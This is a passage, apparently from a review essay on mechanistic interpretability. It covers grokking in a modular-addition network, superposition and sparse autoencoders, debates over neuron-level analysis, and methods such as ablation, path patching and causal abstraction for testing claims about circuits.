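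The account also answers questions of Woodward's kind, such as what would happen if someone deleted frequencies 35 and 52. The table implies that the total for 7 would fall to 3 and the total for 15 to 2.8, so the network should distinguish much less sharply between answers that are eight apart. Someone who knew only that the network computes *a* + *b* modulo 113 could predict every answer it gives when intact, but could not predict the effect of this deletion.

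The mechanism is regular as well. The network answers nearly all of the 12,769 possible pairs correctly, although it trained on only 30% of them. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks.

Nanda and colleagues also explained how the network came to work this way. It memorised its training examples in about 1,400 passes through the data, then gradually built the wave mechanism while its performance on new examples stayed poor. After about 9,400 passes, that performance suddenly improved as training removed the memorised answers. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking. Craver and colleagues would class this history as an etiological explanation, which gives the past causes of something, and the account of the waves as a constitutive one, which shows what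 it consists of. A researcher can have a constitutive explanation without an etiological one, for example by knowing exactly how a network adds but not why training produced that method.

### Why look for mechanisms at all

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that AI researchers need mechanistic explanations for safety. Nobody can test a system on every possible input, so developers need to understand how it works well enough to predict its behaviour in new situations. Methods such as LIME do not provide this understanding, because they explain only one output at a time.

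One of their examples is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness, and highlighting the label as important does not explain why CLIP relies on it. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand.

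Kästner and Crook recommend three activities from the life sciences. Decomposition breaks what a system does into simpler functions, localisation assigns each function to a part, and recomposition puts the system back together to see whether it works. They count the work of Olah's group, which rebuilt curve neurons with hand-set weights, as recomposition. They consider it a severe test because the copy would probably have behaved differently if the explanation had been wrong.

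They want these methods to explain how trained systems work as a whole. But the CLIP example shows only that the methods can explain a particular failure, for which finding one kind of neuron was enough. Explaining a whole system is also conceptually difficult, because Craver and colleagues insist that a mechanism is always a mechanism for something. The worm has a mechanism for backing away, but there is no mechanism of the worm as a whole. On that view, an explanation of a whole language model would be a collection of explanations of the many things it does. The adding network avoids this difficulty because it does only one thing.

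Kästner and Crook answer objections about feasibility by arguing that patterns recur within a network, so researchers need not examine every parameter, and that an explanation can be useful without going down to the weights. They also answer the worry that people may lack the concepts to describe what networks do by arguing that scientists regularly invent new ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more cautious on this point. They present what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the idea that people can understand everything important in such systems, as a conjecture that still needs a precise statement and a proof.

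### A definition with four conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the neural network and not the software around it, such as the programs that pick each word or let the model use tools. This excludes explanations that rely on reading a model's written reasoning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the restriction reflects the field's history, and that model-level explanations may not be enough for systems that run a model many times. The restriction is awkward now because much of the behaviour people worry about comes from agents, which are systems of this kind.

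An ontic explanation refers only to things that really exist. The claim that the aether pushed a bottle, which knocked a pen off a desk, describes a chain of causes, but it is not ontic because there is no aether. An explanation that cites features could fail in the same way, since nobody can directly observe whether a feature is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi respond with a version of the "no miracles" argument, which philosophers use to defend belief in unobservable things such as electrons. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that the network uses them as described, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for the explanation to be badly wrong. The argument is persuasive only if no very different explanation would predict the activations equally well.

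A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process step by step from cause to effect. It differs from a correlation, a general law or an explanation by purpose, such as saying that the heart exists to pump blood. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, like Machamer and colleagues, allow no gaps between the steps. Taken strictly, this requirement would rule out even the account of the adding network until someone explained how its neurons multiply.

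An explanation is falsifiable if a test could show it to be wrong. The account of the adding network is falsifiable because two possible results would have refuted it: deleting frequency 14 could have made no difference, or deleting an unused frequency could have ruined the answers.

The definition also separates two senses of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts also match the network's activations at each layer. A table listing all 12,769 sums would be behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful, because it predicts no intermediate values.

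Faithfulness comes in degrees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." The wave formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the adding network's scores. The network makes smaller errors when researchers replace its scores with the formula's, so most of the remaining 5% is probably noise. A larger model might depend on what a formula leaves out.

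### Is an algorithm a mechanism?

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability as the translation of a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. The word "mechanistic" may not fit this definition, because very different things can carry out the same algorithm. For example, a person with a calculator can use the wave formulas to add 100 and 20. An algorithm on its own seems to be what philosophers call a functional analysis, an account that splits a task into simpler tasks without identifying what performs each of them.

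Locating the algorithm in the adding network's parts answers the doubt. The formulas alone are a functional analysis, but Nanda and colleagues also identified the weights, heads and neurons that carry out the steps, and intervened on them. This extra work was necessary because knowing what a network computes does not reveal how it computes it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which networks trained with different settings learned qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that functional analyses are mechanism sketches, which become full explanations as researchers fill in the parts. If they are right, an algorithm inferred only from a model's behaviour is a first step towards a mechanistic explanation rather than a rival to it.

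A harder version of the doubt is whether the parts themselves are physical. A neuron in an artificial network is an entry in a list of numbers, and the same network can run on many kinds of chip. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that ontic explanations consist of real, physical entities, yet they also describe neural networks as inherently abstract. The simplest way to reconcile these statements is to apply the definition to a network while it is running. Hardware then physically stores each activation, and changing the stored number changes the output. Researchers can leave the transistors out of the explanation for the same reason that a neuroscientist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step.

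This works well for individual neurons but less well for directions. In the adding network, 44 neurons together carry out the computation at frequency 14, and the researchers found that frequency by rewriting the activations as waves. Kästner and Crook allow a part to be spread out in this way. But the same activations can be rewritten in endless ways, and an experiment can show that the network depends on one set of directions without showing that those directions are the best way to divide it into parts.

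## Which parts to divide a network into

The choice of parts determines what a researcher can explain. No single neuron in the adding network computes cos(α + β), so someone who studied its neurons one at a time could easily miss the formula, which is clear from the directions. The choice also limits what a researcher can learn from experiments. Ablation removes the chosen part, and if that part does two jobs, the result won't show which one mattered.

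The design of a transformer narrows the options a little, because it gives no particular reason for a single number in the residual stream to mean anything. Someone could rotate the stream's coordinates and make matching adjustments to every matrix that reads from it or adds to it. Leaving aside the rescaling step, the model would give the same outputs even though every number in the stream had changed.

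Neurons are different, because the model applies its activation function to each one separately. If the function replaces negative numbers with zero, the pair (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). But rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Rotating the neurons therefore changes what the network computes, which is why neurons were the obvious place to look for meaning.

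### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons were hard to interpret. Besides the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, researchers found one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Cammarata recalls two discouraging figures from 2023. Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

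Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is only one explanation for it. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three others. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. Suppose feature A raises two neurons by 0.7 each, while feature B raises the first by 0.7 and lowers the second by 0.7. Both neurons respond to both features, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates A and B perfectly. The other two explanations are that the network represents features non-linearly and that it builds representations without using separate features.

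A neuron can also look polysemantic because the observer has missed what its inputs share. For example, a neuron that fires on texts about lenders and on texts about riversides may be responding to the word "bank".

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

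$$d_A = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

When a feature is present, the network adds that feature's direction to the activations. To detect a feature later, the network multiplies the activations by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The next layer can then replace negative sums with zero.

| Features present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
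|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A occurs alone, the network reads it correctly, because the two false readings are negative and disappear. If A and B occur together, each is read at half strength. If all three occur together, they cancel and the network detects none of them. The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. If each is present in 1 input out of 100, independently of the others, two or more will occur together in about 3 inputs out of 10,000.

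Both neurons in this example are polysemantic. The first rises for A and falls for B and C, and the second rises for B and falls for C. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions, with nearly all of them close to right angles to each other, so most pairs of features interfere only slightly. Researchers have found that small networks trained on artificial data store features this way when the features are rare.

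Storing features this way is easier than computing with them. One toy model seemed to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues found that the model mixes its inputs through a noisy residual stream, and concluded that it probably does not compute in superposition (*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, 2025).

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

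If features overlap like this, researchers need some way to recover their directions from the activations. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network for this purpose. It takes a list of activations *x*, computes a longer list *f*, and tries to rebuild *x* from it:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2 f + b_2$$

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W*₂ is one direction in the SAE's dictionary, and the matching entry of *f* is the amount of that direction in *x*. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants *b*₁ and *b*₂ to reduce this loss, averaged over a very large number of recorded activations:

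$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones, so it penalises inaccuracy. The second adds up the entries of *f*, so it penalises using a lot of the dictionary at once. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for a shorter description. Every direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the entries and lengthening the directions to compensate.

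The second term is needed because more than one description can rebuild the same activations perfectly. In the example above, the activations (1, 0) equal one unit of A. They also equal two units of A plus one each of B and C, since equal amounts of the three cancel out. The penalty is λ for the first description and 4λ for the second.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly a feature is present. With λ = 0.2, the loss for this input is (1 − *f*)² + 0.2*f*, which is lowest at *f* = 0.9, although the correct value is 1. Later designs avoid this by limiting how many entries may be active instead of penalising their size.

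Or suppose A and B often occur together. Their sum, (0.5, 0.87), has length 1, so a fourth direction pointing that way would describe the pair with one unit instead of two. Training may therefore add this direction, even though the network has only three features.

In *Methodological disaster zone*, Potts calls the intuition behind SAEs "fairly clear and precise" but complains that training them is more art than science.

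### What SAEs get wrong

Researchers have to choose the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary might have a single direction for cars, while a larger one has separate directions for taxis, racing cars and so on. This is called feature splitting. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled basis for deciding which dictionary is right.

Reconstruction error is easier to measure. A researcher can replace a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions and see how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into the residual stream usually made a model as weak as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate is for a single layer, and researchers tracing circuits have to insert SAEs at several, which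 may weaken the model further.

Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because of how papers reported the error. A model's loss falls more and more slowly as training compute increases, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Gao agreed in a reply that the common "loss recovered" score is misleading. The score compares the rise in loss caused by the SAE with the enormous rise caused by setting the activations to zero. If the loss is 2 for the intact model, 10 with the activations set to zero and 2.4 with the SAE, the score is 95%, although a rise from 2 to 2.4 may cancel most of the benefit of training. Nanda replied that converting loss into compute is difficult because the right curve for a given model is hard to find, and added that the field did not know how to evaluate SAE quality, but guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

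Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and got features that looked interpretable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists this among several cases in which standard methods give plausible explanations of random networks. A likely reason is that text itself is highly structured. Even a network with random weights produces similar activations each time it processes the same word, so an SAE can find a direction for that word. Some SAE features of trained models clearly do reflect what the model learned, but a good average interpretability score shows this only if the same method scores lower on a random network.

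### Dividing the weights instead

An SAE finds directions that describe the activations economically, and these need not be the ones that later layers use. Weight decomposition starts from the matrices that do the computing. It writes a matrix *W* as a sum of simple components:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad Wx = \sum_c (v_c \cdot x)\, u_c$$

Each component measures how much of the direction *v* is in the input and writes that amount of the direction *u*. Infinitely many sets of components add up to the same matrix, so training looks for a set in which the network needs only a few components on any one input. To test this, the researcher switches off the components that seem unnecessary for that input and checks that the output hardly changes. For example, switching off a component used for arithmetic should make no difference to the output on a passage about gardening. Unlike SAEs,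 this method leaves no unexplained remainder, because the components have to add up to the original matrix.

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) uses a result from VPD, a weight decomposition method from Goodfire, which finds fewer live components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the neurons shared a much larger number of separate computations, one would expect more components than neurons. The count is only suggestive, since a method that looks for a small set of components could merge distinct ones.

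Linsefors does expect something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for it is much greater. If a model has 96 layers, each with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, then 384 neurons write into the stream for each dimension. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

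### The return to neurons

By 2026 most tools for studying language models relied on learned directions, but some researchers had gone back to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as SAE features do, without the need to train a second network.

In October, Cammarata made the bolder claim that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Part of that evidence was a circuit in *Zoom In* that Cammarata and Olah had found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. The neuron for cats and cars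 also has a simpler explanation. Cammarata found that it responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image network from those early studies, with later design improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of those in the new version were. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If the networks were using superposition, neurons in the smaller ones should have combined more unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This resembles feature splitting, except that here the network's own training produced the categories.

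The essay's evidence for language models is less complete. Neurons in current models multiply two numbers, so their activations can be strongly negative as well as positive, and Cammarata calls each sign a "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

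Cammarata thinks most of what still looks polysemantic comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This convincingly explains how the neuron got its meanings, but its activation is still ambiguous, because later parts of the network have to tell the cases apart. The explanation also makes the claim harder to refute, since a patient observer can find some chain of associations between most pairs of things.

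### Measuring how clean the neurons are

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more careful about this. It examines whether Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends on only a few neurons at a time, whether each neuron has only a few roles, and whether a short description can predict when a neuron fires. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small MLPs (the experts) and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

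For the first question, they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Bushnaq's point about SAEs applies here too, so the damage would probably look larger if measured in training compute.

For the second, they traced which earlier parts of the model made a neuron fire and which later parts used its output, then grouped firings with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method improves on judging by eye whether two texts are related, because it assigns two firings the same role only if they work in a similar way.

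For the third, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text usually has nothing to do with the description. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. The agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

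Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, with more than one meaning. Their descriptions work best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range. Haider et al. (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, go further and treat ranges of activation within a neuron as the parts. They found that changing one range altered the intended concept and damaged other concepts much less than masking the whole neuron did.

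*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output, whereas most earlier studies judged neurons by what makes them fire. A neuron can only add a positive or negative multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for one about the author of a Gospel, John. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, though it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs.

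Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's vector kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. To make a model misremember a fact, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts, so a researcher could still read how the model stored the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they steered models with neurons about as well as trained methods do.

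The 1% figure depends on the J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read the vectors. The J-lens estimates what concept a direction stands for from its average effect on later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of the text positions in this average are very noisy and corrupt it. The J-lens might therefore miss a faint second concept.

### Larger models need more neurons

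Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token when loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%.

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in all four families of ordinary (dense) models, which agrees with the Goodfire result. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

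| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

By these numbers, a full explanation of one prediction by the largest Gemma model would have to account for 286,000 neurons at one token. The neurons aren't necessarily polysemantic, since a larger model may do more with each token using neurons that are individually clear.

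inneratom-ai also found that the Goodfire figure flatters the model. In addition to the experts that the router chooses, every token passes through a shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting it, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule and not 7.8%. If one ranks all the neurons together, it needs 12%. And in two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into groups. Whether this is also true of the model that Goodfire tested is unknown.

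Older evidence against dividing networks into neurons comes from AlexNet, an image network from 2012. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared its neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand. This may not hold for current models, if Cammarata is right that early designs made neurons messier.

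The choice of texts may matter more. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what Goodfire's collection contained and suggests trying gibberish, "glitch" tokens that make models behave oddly, and prompts designed to get around safety training. A description that predicts a neuron's behaviour on ordinary web pages may fail on the inputs that safety researchers worry about.

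*Media Monitor* reported that Potts said the October essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. It also reported that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put current understanding of leading models at under 0.01%. The November studies partly address the complaint that the essay was a hunch, because they measured what it mostly asserted. They don't address the complaint that the underlying problems are no easier, which is close to Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about how huge numbers of parts interact.

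### Is there one right way to divide a network?

Much of this debate assumes that a network has one true set of parts. Sharkey and colleagues write about carving networks at their joints, and other researchers refer to "ground truth" features. Williams and colleagues call this the assumption of the One True Decomposition, and think the field has adopted it without argument. Feature splitting is a problem only if either "car" or "taxi" has to be the real unit. Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models that cut across one another and serve different purposes. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

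This view is sensible about grain, but some disputes don't depend on purpose. Whether later neurons read the car out of that set of dog neurons is a question of fact, which researchers can answer by examining the weights and running experiments. Pluralists also need some way to reject the directions that SAEs find in random networks, which can describe the activations well but don't reflect anything learned in training.

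The evidence also suggests that different places in a transformer should be divided into different kinds of parts. Neurons are natural units inside the MLPs because the network processes each one separately, and the 2026 results suggest they are much more usable than researchers had believed. The residual stream has no such natural units, so researchers still have to find directions there.

The choice of parts also depends on the aim of the research. One reliable direction may be enough for monitoring. For assurance, neurons and weight components have an advantage over SAEs because they add up to the whole layer, though explaining only the strongest 8% of neurons still leaves the rest unexplained.

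## How claims about internal parts are tested

A direction can be easy to detect in a network's activations and still have no effect on the network's output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a tiny network that adds three numbers. Its hidden values are the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. Only the sum of all three affects the output. For the input 1, 2, 3, the hidden values are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6.

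A probe can read the sum of the first two numbers off the first hidden value with perfect accuracy, but changing that value never changes the output. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to the result.

### From reading to replacing

A probe can memorise its training examples, so its accuracy alone does not show that the information is present in the network. Geiger and colleagues therefore also trained their probes on random labels, to see how much of the accuracy came from the probe itself. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the network may store it in a form that the probe is too simple to detect.

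Ablation tests whether the network depends on a part. In the tiny network, setting the first hidden value to zero leaves the output at 6, while setting the second to zero changes the output to 0. In a larger network, setting an activation to zero can be a poor test. If the activation normally stays between 9 and 11, later parts may rely on it being about 10, and setting it to zero disrupts them even if they don't use its variation between inputs. Replacing the activation with its average removes only that variation.

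Ablation shows that a part matters, but not what it contributes. Patching can show this, because each replacement activation should lead to a particular new answer.

### The circuit that finds Mary

The best-known circuit in a language model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues described it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), after finding it in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. They called the task indirect object identification and generated sentences for it from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by subtracting the model's score for the repeated name from its score for the correct one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

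The researchers worked backwards from the model's output. For each attention head, they replaced what it produced on the original sentence with what it produced on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They let this change reach the output only along paths that avoided other heads. They called this method path patching. Once they knew which heads affected the output directly, they used the same method to find the heads that affected those.

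The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Its main route has three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record where the name has already appeared.
2. At the final word, S-inhibition heads pick up this record and steer the next heads' attention away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Induction heads, helped by heads that attend to the previous token, do the same job as the duplicate token heads. Negative name movers lower the score of the correct name, perhaps to stop the model from being too confident.

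Wang and colleagues discovered the last group when they ablated all the name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, had started copying the name. This self-repair shows why a weak effect after ablation doesn't prove that a part was unimportant. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused the self-repair, but they did not test this.

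One of the three criteria for judging the circuit was faithfulness, meaning whether it performs as well as the whole model. With every head outside the circuit replaced by its average activation, the circuit reached a score difference of 3.10, or 87% of the whole model's.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses. If a model had two copies of a mechanism, a circuit with only one of them could still be perfectly faithful. Removing that copy from both the circuit and the model would reveal the omission, because the circuit would fail while the model kept working. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both and compared the results. The gaps were small when they removed random sets or whole groups, but a search for the worst set found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire score difference.

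The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. With those other heads removed, every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original score difference.

If Wang and colleagues had tested only faithfulness, a worse explanation would have scored higher. A simpler circuit without the backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit, but it did worse when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. The faithfulness test also left the unexplained MLPs in place, and the model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

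Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, repeating the correct name should make it choose the wrong one more often. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" instead gave only 0.4%, so the errors were not caused simply by adding a sentence. This is good evidence for the duplicate-detection step, though they conceded that someone could have found the weakness without knowing the circuit.

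Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score.

### The score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with different kinds of ablation. Several reasonable changes moved the faithfulness score far from 87%.

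| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between parts instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% in one version |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token, not just where the circuit says a head is inactive | Lower |
| Compute the average activation from more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Higher |

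The last change is only in the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's score differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both pairs average 3, so the circuit scores 100% if the differences are averaged before dividing. If the percentage is calculated for each prompt first, the results are 200% and 80%, which average 140%.

A score above 100% is also a mismatch, because it means that the circuit's output favours the correct name more strongly than the whole model's does. When scores are averaged, it can cancel out low scores on other prompts. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, and concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports similar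 mismatches for other circuits, with a faithfulness of 3.48 for one and 0.07 for another, where 1 is a perfect match.

Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different things. All the sentences in the task call for a name at the end, so replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves that information, and the test covers only whether the circuit can select the right name. Setting activations to zero removes that information, so the test also covers whether the circuit can predict that a name comes next.

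Miller and colleagues showed that the choice of ablation can change which connections count as part of a circuit. They used small transformers whose weights came from a known program. In one, a connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. It counts as part of the circuit when its value is replaced with zero, but not when its value is replaced with the identical one from another input. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail because earlier researchers searched with one kind of ablation and scored the results against a circuit defined with the other. When the two matched, all three methods found the circuit perfectly. A faithfulness score therefore means little without a description of the ablation, and researchers can compare two circuits only if they test both in the same way.

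### Comparing a network with an algorithm

A circuit shows where a computation happens, but researchers also want to know which algorithm the parts carry out. Causal abstraction gives a formal test. Roughly, an algorithm is a correct high-level description of a network if changing the network's parts always has the same effect as changing the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as:

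$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function ω gives the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation requires that, for every intervention ω covers, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same values as making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

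Researchers test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input, replace some of its activations with those from a source input, and make the same swap in the algorithm. The algorithm's output is then an exact prediction of what the network should output.

Suppose another network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first adds two of them and stores the result at location *L*₁. The base input is 1, 2, 3, which gives 6. The source input is 4, 5, 6, for which the intermediate sum is 9. If a researcher puts the activations from *L*₁ in the source run into the base run, the network should compute 9 + 3 and output 12. Other hypotheses predict other answers:

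| What *L*₁ supplies to the rest of the network | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| The first number only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The sum of all three numbers | 15 |
| Nothing that later parts use | 6 |

One swap might give the right answer by luck, so researchers try many pairs of inputs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of these swaps that give the same output in the network and the algorithm:

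$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{swaps where the two outputs agree}}{\text{swaps tested}}$$

If the outputs agree in 90 of 100 swaps, the accuracy is 90%. For a yes-or-no task, random answers would score about 50%. Swaps that shouldn't change the answer can also inflate the accuracy, because swapping a location the model doesn't use would leave the answer unchanged too.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a Google language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tested whether BERT followed an algorithm that compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results. Probes could detect the comparison between the objects of the sentences at nearly every location, but swaps showed that it affected the answer at only a few. For most steps of the algorithm, BERT behaved as predicted on a substantial subset of 1,000 examples.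 An older kind of network behaved as predicted on much smaller subsets. It got 46% of a hard test right, compared with BERT's 88%.

The method has to allow for variables that do not line up with neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations and then swaps some of the rotated coordinates. One test network had to judge whether two pairs of objects were either both matching or both mismatched. The researchers could not find its intermediate steps in groups of neurons, but they found them after rotating the activations.

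### Maps that can match anything

A rotation is a fairly simple map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the map, almost any network can match any algorithm for the task it performs. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer preserves enough information to identify the input.
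- Some setting of each layer's activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the map can contain the algorithm. A layer's activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can recover the input and calculate the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to the required output. We therefore learn hardly anything about the network from the match, which mostly reflects the map.

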